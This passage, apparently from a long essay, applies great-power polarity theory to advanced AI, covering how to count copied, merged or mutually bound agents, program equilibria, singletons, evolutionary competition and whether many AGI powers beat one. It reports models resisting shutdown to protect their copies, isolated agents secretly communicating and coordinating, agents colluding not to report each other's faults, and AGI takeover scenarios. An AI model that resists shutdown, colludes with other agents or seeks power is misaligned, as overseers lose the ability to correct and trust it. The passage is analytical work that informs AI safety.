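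However, only states with enough resources can choose to become great powers, and Luxembourg is not one of them. Politics may still determine which of the candidates take up the role. The objection also depends on how poles are measured. If Glaser is right that armies should not count, the United States was as much of a pole after its troops came home as before, and its choice changed only how it used its position.

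Legro's remaining objection is that the structure of international politics consists of ideas as well as capabilities. Two systems with the same number of poles can have different rules about conquest, trade or the rights of small states, and great powers compete to write those rules because influence is easier to exert when others accept them. In his view, the Cold War was as much a contest over such principles as a result of two superpowers fearing each other. Waltz could accept most of this and still hold that the number of powers matters, so the objection mainly counts against treating that number as a complete description of the system.

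### The case for keeping polarity

Defenders of polarity can first point to the shortage of cases. Most systems in history have been multipolar, so a study has few bipolar or unipolar systems to compare them with and can easily miss a real effect. Null results such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman are therefore weaker evidence against polarity than they appear. But the shortage also weakens the argument for polarity, since Waltz's favourite evidence was a single case, the Cold War.

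Nuclear weapons complicate that case further because the two-power system and the nuclear age began at about the same time, so it is hard to say which of them kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting. Hopf credited nuclear weapons. Waltz himself wrote in 1993 that nuclear weapons would restore much of the simplicity of a two-power world even if there were many powers. According to the Stimson Center, a multipolar system has yet to take hold in the nuclear age, so nobody has been able to test his claim.

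A better defence is that polarity works in combination with other factors, which Legro accepts. If the effect of one cause depends on another, analysts cannot start with polarity and add other causes afterwards, the habit Legro criticised. For example, a single leading power may make other states feel safer, but only if it is benign. Legro notes that a unipolar world under Nazi Germany would have been very different. On this view, the number of powers matters because it determines how much depends on the character of each.

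Powell (1996) gives a related reason why the number of poles alone predicts so little. In his analysis, the probability of war depends on the gap between the status quo and the distribution of power. Suppose two states each hold half of a disputed territory and each expect to win about half of it in a war. Neither has much reason to fight. If one comes to expect 80%, it has a reason to demand more, even though there are still only two powers.

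Polarity may also influence the kind of war more than the amount. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro argues that unipolarity is not peaceful, and he counts the United States as at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. He expects a dominant state to clash with small states that resist it. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found that American interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990, even after controlling for earlier interventions and other variables. They add that unipolarity may draw the dominant state into more disputes without necessarily making the whole system more violent. This evidence comes from one country and one change of polarity, so it can't separate the effects of being the only superpower from those of being the United States.

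Even critics of the term "polarity" have kept using it. In 2016 Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth called polarity a blunt tool that forces an all-or-nothing choice, and proposed a notation that separates the superpower from a rising challenger and the other great powers. In 2023 they described an age of "partial unipolarity". *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* defends using the term on the grounds that it describes how many great powers there are and is not a theory of what they will do. That is a fair defense of polarity as a label, but a main axis also has to pass the resemblance test.

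### What carries over to AI

Wayman's separation of power from alliances is useful for any scheme that puts polarity first. Two AI superpowers could each lead a fixed bloc or deal with a shifting set of partners, and the word "bipolar" covers both cases. His twentieth-century figures give some reason to think that shifting partnerships are safer. Mansfield's point about concentration also applies, since a world with five equal AI powers would be very different from one with a giant and four small rivals.

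Powell's gap may matter more after AGI. Treaties, borders and shares of trade change slowly, so if AGI changes the relative strength of states in a few years, the gap could become dangerous however many great powers there are.

Legro objects that the number of poles depends on governments' own decisions. This counts against polarity on the causal test but in its favour on the leverage test, because governments can try to change the number.

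The null results are much weaker evidence about AI, because no past unipolar power was a singleton. They can't show that a singleton would make little difference, just as measuring water at 10°C and 40°C can't show that it will not boil. Haas's sample does include Hawaii, which King Kamehameha I had united by 1810. His successors ruled all the islands but could not keep out foreign powers, and the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898.

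A record of wars also cannot show whether the subjects of a singleton would be free or prosperous.

The powers in that record were nearly all states, which rarely merge or multiply quickly. Wayman could measure polarity every five years and miss little, but a count of AI agents might be out of date within a day.

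## How do you count powers when AI agents can copy, merge and bind each other?

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can run as thousands of copies at once, which a state cannot do. Two agents might one day hand everything they control to a new agent that serves them both, whereas rival states hardly ever merge voluntarily. Agents might also make promises they cannot break, which governments have no sure way to do. These differences make it harder to tell where one power ends and the next begins, so two careful readers are less likely to put the same future in the same place on the polarity axis.

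### One copy or a thousand

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, several of the agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant and its copies could be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

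They argue that agents should be counted by their goals, and they explain why using twins named Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what either of them does, and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

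Goals are hard to observe, however. Comparing how two copies behave may not reveal whether they pursue the same goal. An agent may also receive new software, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains, and no rule settles when it became a different agent.

The number of separate agents inside a power can change how it behaves in war. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He then imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who want to live would not attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death.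 A superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its dead as it built new hardware. If one power is made up of such individuals and the other is a superorganism, there are still two powers, but the threat of retaliation deters only the first.

The copies Shulman describes stay loyal because a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces each one after a short time, before its values can drift. He thinks such a group could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force, with as many watchers as people to watch. Willing members may not be hard to find, since in a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

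The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, but nations achieve much less. Copies that take on different jobs have to adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into a single mind. Resetting every copy to one saved state keeps their values uniform, but a version that is good on average will lose to a specialist at each task. Hanson expected copies of one highly trained worker to coordinate a bit better than strangers do, and otherwise to rely on property, contracts and trade. If he is right, the copies of one person, which his 2016 book *The Age of Em* calls a clan, are more like an extended family than a state, and a world full of copies still contains many actors.

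Today's AI models fit neither account exactly. A developer can retrain a model once and send the new version to every copy, which weakens Hanson's point about pooling what the copies have learned. But the copies diverge because they work for different users, with different instructions and memories.

There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. In tests described by Arbel and colleagues, Palisade Research told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies, though the message may simply have put the idea of self-preservation into the models' context.

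*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested five models more directly, by training versions of them to hold a particular view of what they are. Versions trained to identify with the whole agent, including its tools, recognised an identical deployment as themselves in 85–100% of responses. They accepted replacement by an identical deployment in 75–100% of responses. They accepted replacement by an unrelated deployment in no more than 9%, except for one model, which did so in 50%. In four of the five models, these versions objected less often to the deletion of their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, than versions that identified with the weights alone. The experiments recorded only answers to questions, and a model that says it accepts replacement might still resist it. But if the pattern holds in more capable systems, the number of agents among many copies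 will depend partly on how developers choose to train them.

### Merging instead of fighting

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because of secrecy. Merging avoids much of this, but the new firm has to supervise managers and staff who have aims of their own. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dai (2008) argued that two AIs could merge without needing this supervision. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and property to it. The new AI would not need supervision because it would have no private aims.

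Such a merger can leave both sides better off than a war. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A merger that gives their goals shares of 0.6 and 0.4 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both gain. Any merger that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 of the prize is better than war for both. The width of that range, 0.2, is the part of the prize that war would have destroyed.

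The bargain can fail if the two disagree about the odds. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.8 and B puts its chance at 0.5, A will demand at least 0.64 and B at least 0.40, which together exceed the prize. Agents that could examine each other's forces closely might agree on the odds more often than governments do, and so fight less.

The weights also need care. If each side values the prize in proportion to its share, an AI that maximises 0.6 times A's goal plus 0.4 times B's will spend everything on A's, because each unit of resources counts for more there. B would rather fight than get nothing. The AI will divide the prize 60:40 if the value each side places on its share grows logarithmically, so that extra resources matter less the more it has. Otherwise the builders have to instruct the AI to divide the prize, or to draw lots with a 60% chance of pursuing A's goal alone. The draw is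 also worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B in advance, but a loser that had kept its weapons would go to war, because fighting is worth more than nothing. Dai's version avoids this problem because A and B hand over everything they own, so neither can go back on the deal.

Dai thought checking a new AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. For minds that could not merge, he suggested that each rewrite itself to pursue one combined goal while a trusted outsider checks the result. He noted that this process might stop when only two groups remained, since there would be no outsider left to trust. Joint rewriting might therefore leave two powers where merging could leave one.

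Sceptics doubt that either would work. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AIs may have no explicit goals to average, in which case merging their goals makes little more sense than merging two people's goals. Building a new AI does not solve this problem, because A and B would still have to specify what each wants, and a neural network may be no better at that than a person.

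Human control could also hinder mergers between AIs. Another post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not. A merger would in effect need the consent of the people in charge on both sides. The more firmly owners control their agents, the more a merger of agents resembles a merger of companies or a union of states, which people already know how to count.

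### Promises that hold

Separate powers can act as one if they can make binding commitments to each other. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it, even when breaking it would benefit the promiser. Governments try to make their commitments credible by signing treaties or stationing troops on an ally's soil. Game theorists have studied a stronger method, in which each player hands its decision to a program that the other player's program can read.

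Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once end up with 1 each. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let the players submit programs instead of moves. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The players cooperate in a single meeting, without a court to punish cheats or future dealings to protect.

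Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others acted against it. In the war example, if war is the worst that A and B can do to each other, this covers every division that gives A at least 0.48 and B at least 0.32, the same range as for a merger. A and B could therefore settle their dispute as firmly as if they had merged, while remaining two agents with two goals. The proof does not show which division they would choose. They have to agree on one beforehand, because they must submit matching programs.

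Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's arrangement "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A single extra space in one program would make both sides defect. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than to its exact text. A program could run its opponent and copy the result, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Oesterheld solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

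A program could instead search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defect if it finds none within a set length. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put the theory into a form that a computer can check, and extended it to agents that have only partial knowledge of each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that could last and the amount that emerged as successful programs spread. The programs were simple, so these experiments are weak evidence about deployed AI. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that agents that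 can bind themselves might agree not to report each other's faults, which is a danger because people often rely on AI agents to check one another.

Language models can already write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

It is much less certain that large AI systems could read each other well enough to rely on the results. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares the idea to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using a language model to interpret the other side's program, which is more practical but gives up the certainty that made Tennenholtz's program work. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), cryptographic proof of what a model computed gives the strongest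 guarantee, but it takes so much extra computing that it suits only models of limited size. Even then, knowing which model produced an answer tells you little about what it will do next. Agents could rely on reputation instead, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this requires a persistent identity, since an agent could otherwise cheat and return under a new one.

It may be possible to bind an agent without inspecting its internals. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent under a contract that caps spending at €2,000 and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent works inside a sealed program, the Airlock, and must attach a mathematical proof to every booking that the booking keeps to the contract. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot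 produce a valid proof, and the Airlock blocks the booking. The family does not have to trust the agent, but it does have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the contract's description of how the outside world works.

Ciliberto and colleagues develop this scheme for one agent under one contract, and it works because the agent can reach the world only through the Airlock. A great power would have weapons and other agents outside it. Its promise not to attack would give little assurance until it put those under the same control.

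Shulman proposed that joint teams of copies, some from each side, check whether two states keep their promises to each other. The teams would inspect both countries from inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Any member could alert the world to a violation, and regular resets to a saved state would erase the secrets they had seen. The resets would answer Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspectors of military AI would have to learn too much. Shulman thought such arrangements, on a larger scale, could join many superorganisms into a singleton.

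Bostrom would agree that promises alone could create a singleton, as his self-enforcing moral code would if it coordinated behaviour across all of world society. A binding ban on one kind of weapon would coordinate far less than that, but binding rules on weapons, territory and taxes might come close. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether a world with many binding treaties has a singleton.

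### One world, four counts

Suppose four owners hold all the hardware that runs advanced AI: the states Northland and Southland have 40% and 30%, and the companies Kestrel and Heron have 20% and 10%. Northland and Kestrel run copies of one model, while Southland and Heron run copies of another. Northland's agents have picked up two goals, one in the army, which uses 25% of the world's AI hardware, and another in the civil ministries, which use 15%. Each of the other three owners has agents that share a single, distinct goal. Northland and Southland have also made an unbreakable promise to settle their disputes peacefully and to act together towards everyone else.

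The effective number of powers takes account of their size. It is one divided by the sum of the squared power shares, so it is lower for unequal powers than for the same number of equal ones. It belongs to the same family as the concentration measures that Mansfield recommended for counting great powers. The four owners have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares add up to 0.30, so the effective number is 3.3. If the two largest owners merged, the shares would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the effective number would fall to 1.85.

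| Unit | Shares of hardware | Number of powers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 4 | 3.33 |
| Model | 60%, 40% | 2 | 1.92 |
| Goal | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 5 | 4.44 |
| Binding coalition | 70%, 20%, 10% | 3 | 1.85 |

Each count suits a different question. Owners are the right unit for working out who collects the profits, and goals for predicting what agents do when nobody is watching. Coalitions matter most for predicting war. Models matter if a fault in one could disable 60% of the world's advanced AI at once. LessWrong defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over, but this doesn't settle which unit to count. If the model that Northland and Kestrel share drove out its competitor, counting models would give a single AI in charge, while counting owners could still give two powers.

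The effective number depends more than a plain count does on who merges. If Kestrel and Heron merged, the plain count of owners would fall from four to three, as it would if Northland and Southland merged, but the effective number would fall only from 3.3 to 2.9. The effective number is even more sensitive to copying. If Northland ran a thousand equal copies and each counted as a power, its 40% share would add almost nothing to the sum of squares, and the world's effective number would rise from 3.3 to 7.1 with no change in hardware. The effective number also doesn't show who is ahead. It is nearly the same for the model count and the coalition count, but the leader has 60% against a single rival's 40% in the model count, and 70% against two much smaller rivals in the coalition count.

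Agents with the same owner may not all act together, in practice as well as in an invented world. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of one developer's agents had communicated, though they ran on more than one model and were supposedly isolated from each other. About 700 of them had acted together. Counting by owner gives one power and counting by instance gives roughly 1,200, but neither identifies the group of about 700 that acted together.

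### Counting owners and hardware

A scheme can avoid most of these difficulties by counting owners instead of agents. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the task of tying every AI action to a responsible human, and compare it to the rules requiring banks to identify their customers. Measuring hardware helps because every agent runs on somebody's chips, and copying an agent creates no new chips. A thousand copies of Northland's model still share the 40% of hardware that one copy could have used. If a scheme measures power by hardware and credits it to the owner, copying leaves the count unchanged, and a merger changes it only if ownership of the hardware changes.

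Arbel and colleagues would extend this approach to agents that act with little supervision. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property and sign contracts, and each official act would carry a digital certificate identifying the company and, through it, the owners. AIs need money, energy and above all computing power whatever their goals, so the AIs running an A-corp would have strong reasons to share control only with others that have the same goals. A company run by AIs with conflicting goals would waste its resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave as coherent agents. If they are right, counting A-corps would be a fair substitute for counting goals, which nobody can observe directly.

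That substitute depends on law. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough owners to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so governments would have to require them. A registry could work inside one country, but polarity is mostly about relations between countries, and no authority above countries could run an international one.

Ownership can also be a poor guide to control. A company may own a data centre in another country, whose government could seize it, and rent its chips to a third party. Northland owns the hardware that its army's agents use, but if those agents ignored its orders, its 40% share would overstate its power.

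Promises are harder still, because a list of who owns which chips doesn't show them. A partial solution, based on Wayman's separation of power from alliances, is to count owners by their hardware and list their binding agreements separately. Northland's world would then have four owners, two of which act as a bloc with 70% of the hardware. This description is longer than "multipolar" or "bipolar", but two readers with the same facts would probably agree on it, unless the promise was secret.

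## Why might the number of powers decide the long-run outcome?

The case for the polarity axis rests on the ability to solve global coordination problems, the one ability all singletons share. Bostrom named four such problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top.

### Four problems for a world of many powers

Arms races are the most familiar of the four. New weapons might cause human extinction, and an arms race is expensive even if nobody uses them. Suppose two equal rivals each spend 20% of their output on weapons. If both spent 2%, they would still be equally strong, and each could use the 18% of its output that it saved for other things. But if only one cut its spending, the other could dominate it.

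A race to colonise space could waste far more. Bostrom cited a model by Hanson in which colonists who compete to spread as fast as possible burn up the "cosmic commons", the resources in space that nobody owns yet.

Extreme inequality could arise if one state, group or person gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom acknowledged that the winner might form a singleton of its own, but argued that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This problem is therefore a reason to prefer one kind of singleton to another, and a polarity axis does not distinguish between them.

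The remaining problem is that evolutionary competition among many agents might gradually favour forms of life that nobody would want. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed.

Some of these problems are easier than others to solve without a single power. In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, so powers that can make binding promises could end it by agreement. In other contests, some agents win because their values make them more competitive, and they have no reason to stop. The evolutionary problem is largely of the second kind, which is harder to solve by agreement, so the case for the polarity axis depends mainly on it.

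### The risk of a bad singleton

Bostrom weighed these advantages against a serious danger. If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no outside world to correct it. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may eventually reach it. Its people can also see better societies abroad and demand reform.

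Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger. But people would need that variety most if the singleton went bad, and a bad singleton could abolish it.

The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that competition for control of the one powerful organisation would be intense and would favour ruthless people. It also argues that the organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. Finally, it warns, as Karl Mueller does, that rivals might attack just because they believed a takeover was near. This danger comes from the attempt to create a singleton, so a scheme that classifies only the end state would miss it.

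The post also argues that unipolar government has historically been associated with totalitarianism and even genocide. Those states all had neighbours, so their history can't show how often a singleton would go bad, but it does show how much harm a government can do even when the outside correction Bostrom described is available.

### How competition could wear away what people value

In the evolutionary argument, from *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a society of emulations that can hire specialist programs for arithmetic, language and even deciding how to live. Emulations that keep doing these things for themselves are less efficient than those that outsource, so their share of the population shrinks. The result might be a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it to benefit. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive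 work, because those who spend time on music, friendship or play fall behind.

The argument rests on four premises:

- Some agents sacrifice more than others for the sake of growth.
- Their copies and successors inherit this willingness.
- Faster growth brings a larger share of resources and influence.
- Nobody can change what competition rewards.

If all four hold, the agents that sacrifice most will end up with nearly everything, even if they start as a small minority.

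How long this takes depends mostly on the growth rate. Suppose one group reinvests all its income and grows at a rate r, while another spends a fraction c of its income on things it enjoys and grows at (1 − c)r. After t years, the ratio of the first group's resources to the second's has risen by a factor of e^(crt). If the first group starts with 1% of all resources, and the second starts with the rest and spends 10% of its income, the two hold equal resources after ln(99)/(0.1r) years. That is about 1,500 years if r is 3% a year, but only 46 years if r is 100%. Bostrom thought a population of emulations might double in days or less.

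The second group keeps growing in this example, but its share shrinks. Bostrom therefore distinguished two outcomes for the losers. They might either run out of resources and die out or survive indefinitely with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considered even the second a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere would be less troubled by that outcome.

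Most people today don't live for growth or for having as many descendants as they can, which may seem to refute the argument. Bostrom replied that human preferences have not caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted the most descendants would donate to every sperm bank he could, and hardly anyone does. Some groups come closer to maximizing their descendants than others, such as the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and averaged nine births per woman. Average incomes have risen because the world economy has grown faster than the population, but Bostrom did not expect this to last once minds could copy themselves.

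Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may be an example. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

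Assadi admits that modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as stricter limits on nuclear power than on more dangerous fossil fuels. But people can sustain such choices while they live well above subsistence. Rapid technological change also alters what counts as an advantage before competition has time to eliminate the losers. If technology eventually stops advancing and incomes stop rising, competition could become much harsher.

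Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that saving and investing would be enough to protect agents with good values. Stronger competitors might steal from them or persuade governments to write unfair laws. The agents' values might change over time, or their descendants might not share them. And if a million people all want good lives to exist in the distant future, each has little reason to pay for them, because one person's contribution hardly matters.

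A single state could tax outsourcing and subsidise worthwhile activities within its borders, but this would reduce its output, and less scrupulous rivals would overtake it. It might even abandon the policy early because it foresaw this. A singleton has no external competitors, so Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

He qualified this conclusion. He claimed only that there is no strong reason to assume evolution will go well, not that it would go badly by default. He also warned that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

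### Can good agents copy the winners?

The weakest premise may be that valuing something besides growth slows an agent down. An agent could compete as hard as anyone else and pursue its other values afterwards. For example, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happiness could behave exactly like one that wants to fill it with paperclips until the competition is over. Carlsmith discusses this idea as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

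Assadi credits Shulman with an early version of this argument, from 2012, about the race to settle space. A self-copying probe needs fuel, machinery and a vast amount of information, so an extra instruction to build happy societies at the end of the race would add almost nothing to its load. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be 0.01 light-years behind a rival after 10 billion light-years, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light. That gap would matter in an endless race, but this race ends because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

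The plan's followers would have to put off most of what they value for billions of years, and Assadi is unsure that people would be willing to wait that long. Carlsmith points to another danger, that competition rewards agents who come to value growth for its own sake, so agents that compete for long enough might forget why they were competing.

Carlsmith also describes opponents that good agents can't fully imitate. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, would defeat its own purpose by copying them. It couldn't bargain with them either, because they like burning galaxies.

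He also gives more everyday examples. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may cause suffering, which good agents would count as a loss even if they won. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, and spend resources to keep their values from drifting when their rivals don't care about drift. Some values may also be easier than others to spread by persuasion.

Carlsmith concedes that he chooses which rival good values have to compete with. It would be surprising if good values could keep pace with every possible rival, but the most dangerous rivals may never appear. Bad agents can also have scruples and weaknesses.

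Much depends on whether a settled region of space is easy to defend. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter also warns that defence might not stop vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could let an agent with few resources destroy everything. Preventing it might require policing everywhere, which would be a strong argument for a singleton, but nobody knows whether any agent could trigger it.

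A world of locusts might also be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and consciousness may come with such intelligence. Carlsmith compares the result to nature, which people already disagree about. He still thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad.

Stopping competition would not guarantee a good future either. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) thinks it is unclear whether competition or a unified governing structure will shape the future, and that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering.

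### Does controlling competition take a singleton?

Assadi describes three ways to prevent an evolutionary future, and only one of them is a world government. Several powers could cooperate closely enough to forbid practices that none of them wants. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another and needed no outside authority. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands in this way.

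If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these protections, its probability is at least the product of three others:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't give numbers, but if the three probabilities were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least 0.21. Of the 0.7 probability of having no world government, 0.49 would belong to futures with at least one of the other protections. Most worlds without a world government could therefore still avoid an evolutionary future.

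An advocate of the polarity axis could reply that coordination strong enough to control evolution worldwide would itself be a singleton. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, and he thought a war between many agents might produce such an alliance if the winners could permanently commit to it. But this reply makes it nearly true by definition that only a singleton can control evolution. An axis based on this definition would measure how well the world coordinates more than how many powers it has. Defensive advantage would remain an exception, since it lets separate societies survive without coordinating.

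Any solution that relies on control also has drawbacks. Carlsmith notes that stopping locusts might require limits on reproduction, space settlement, technology and military strength, and bans on creating some kinds of agent. The people in charge might use those powers to crush rivals or prevent all change. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

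A controlling power would also have to last. As Assadi points out, a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

### A lottery or a portfolio

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude the opposite, that people would probably be safer with many powers. They discuss AGIs that seek power and act autonomously, and call an AGI aligned if its values match humanity's. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others and becomes superintelligent, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of superintelligent AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

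Let x be the share of the future that aligned AGIs control. One power therefore gives x = 1 with probability 0.1 and x = 0 otherwise, while a very large number of equal powers almost certainly gives x = 0.1. Which is better depends on how valuable it is for aligned AGIs to control only part of the future.

If the value of a future is x, one power and many powers both have an expected value of 0.1. If the value is the square root of x, a small share is worth a lot, and many powers have the higher expected value, 0.32 compared with 0.1. If the value is x squared, a future in which aligned AGIs control only a little is worth almost nothing, and one power has the higher expected value, 0.1 compared with 0.01.

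The square root suits someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live well, since a tenth of the resources of space would be far more than enough. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might value every additional galaxy equally and use x itself. Using x squared makes sense if good societies can achieve little unless they control nearly everything, for example because a few hostile neighbours could ruin what they build.

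Schemes that put every world with two or more powers in the same category hide another important difference. With only a few powers, there is a good chance that none is aligned:

| Number of equal powers | Chance that none is aligned | Value x | Value √x | Value x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.019 |
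| Very many | Almost 0% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

With two powers, the expected values are still fairly close to those of the lottery.

The calculation also assumes that each AGI's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers use similar methods, the same mistake may affect many AGIs. In the extreme case, every AGI runs on the same model, so either all are aligned or none is, and the expected value is 0.1 in every column, regardless of the number of powers. The diversity of models may therefore matter as much as the number of powers.

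Conflict could reduce the value of the portfolio. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about long, indecisive wars in which humans are the civilian casualties. Suppose such wars destroy a fraction L of all resources, so that aligned powers keep 0.1(1 − L). If value is proportional to that amount, even a small loss makes the lottery better. If value is its square root, having many powers remains better until war has destroyed 90% of resources. If war instead carries a risk q of destroying everything, the expected value under the square root is 0.32(1 − q), so having many powers remains better until q reaches about 68%.

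Competition could reduce it too. In the earlier growth example, one group lost its lead by spending 10% of its income on other things. If aligned powers start with a tenth of all resources and also spend 10% of their income this way while r is 100%, their share falls to 1% after about 24 years. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so at that point the portfolio is worth no more than the lottery, and its value keeps falling. The portfolio argument therefore works only if good agents can copy the winning strategy or there is some way to restrain competition.

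The odds may also be different in the one-power case. A developer far ahead of its rivals might have time to work carefully on alignment, which would raise the chance of a good singleton above 10%. A developer that won by rushing that work would probably have worse odds. If the odds differ, it is misleading to compare one power with many by assuming the same odds in both cases.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might keep some influence in a world of mostly unaligned AGIs by joining coalitions, as small states do. Small states usually have something to offer their allies, such as territory or votes, but it is less clear what humans could offer a superintelligence, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not say. They only tentatively prefer many powers, and most of their paper models how the timing of attacks and defences affects which outcome is likely.

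### AI monotheism and AI polytheism

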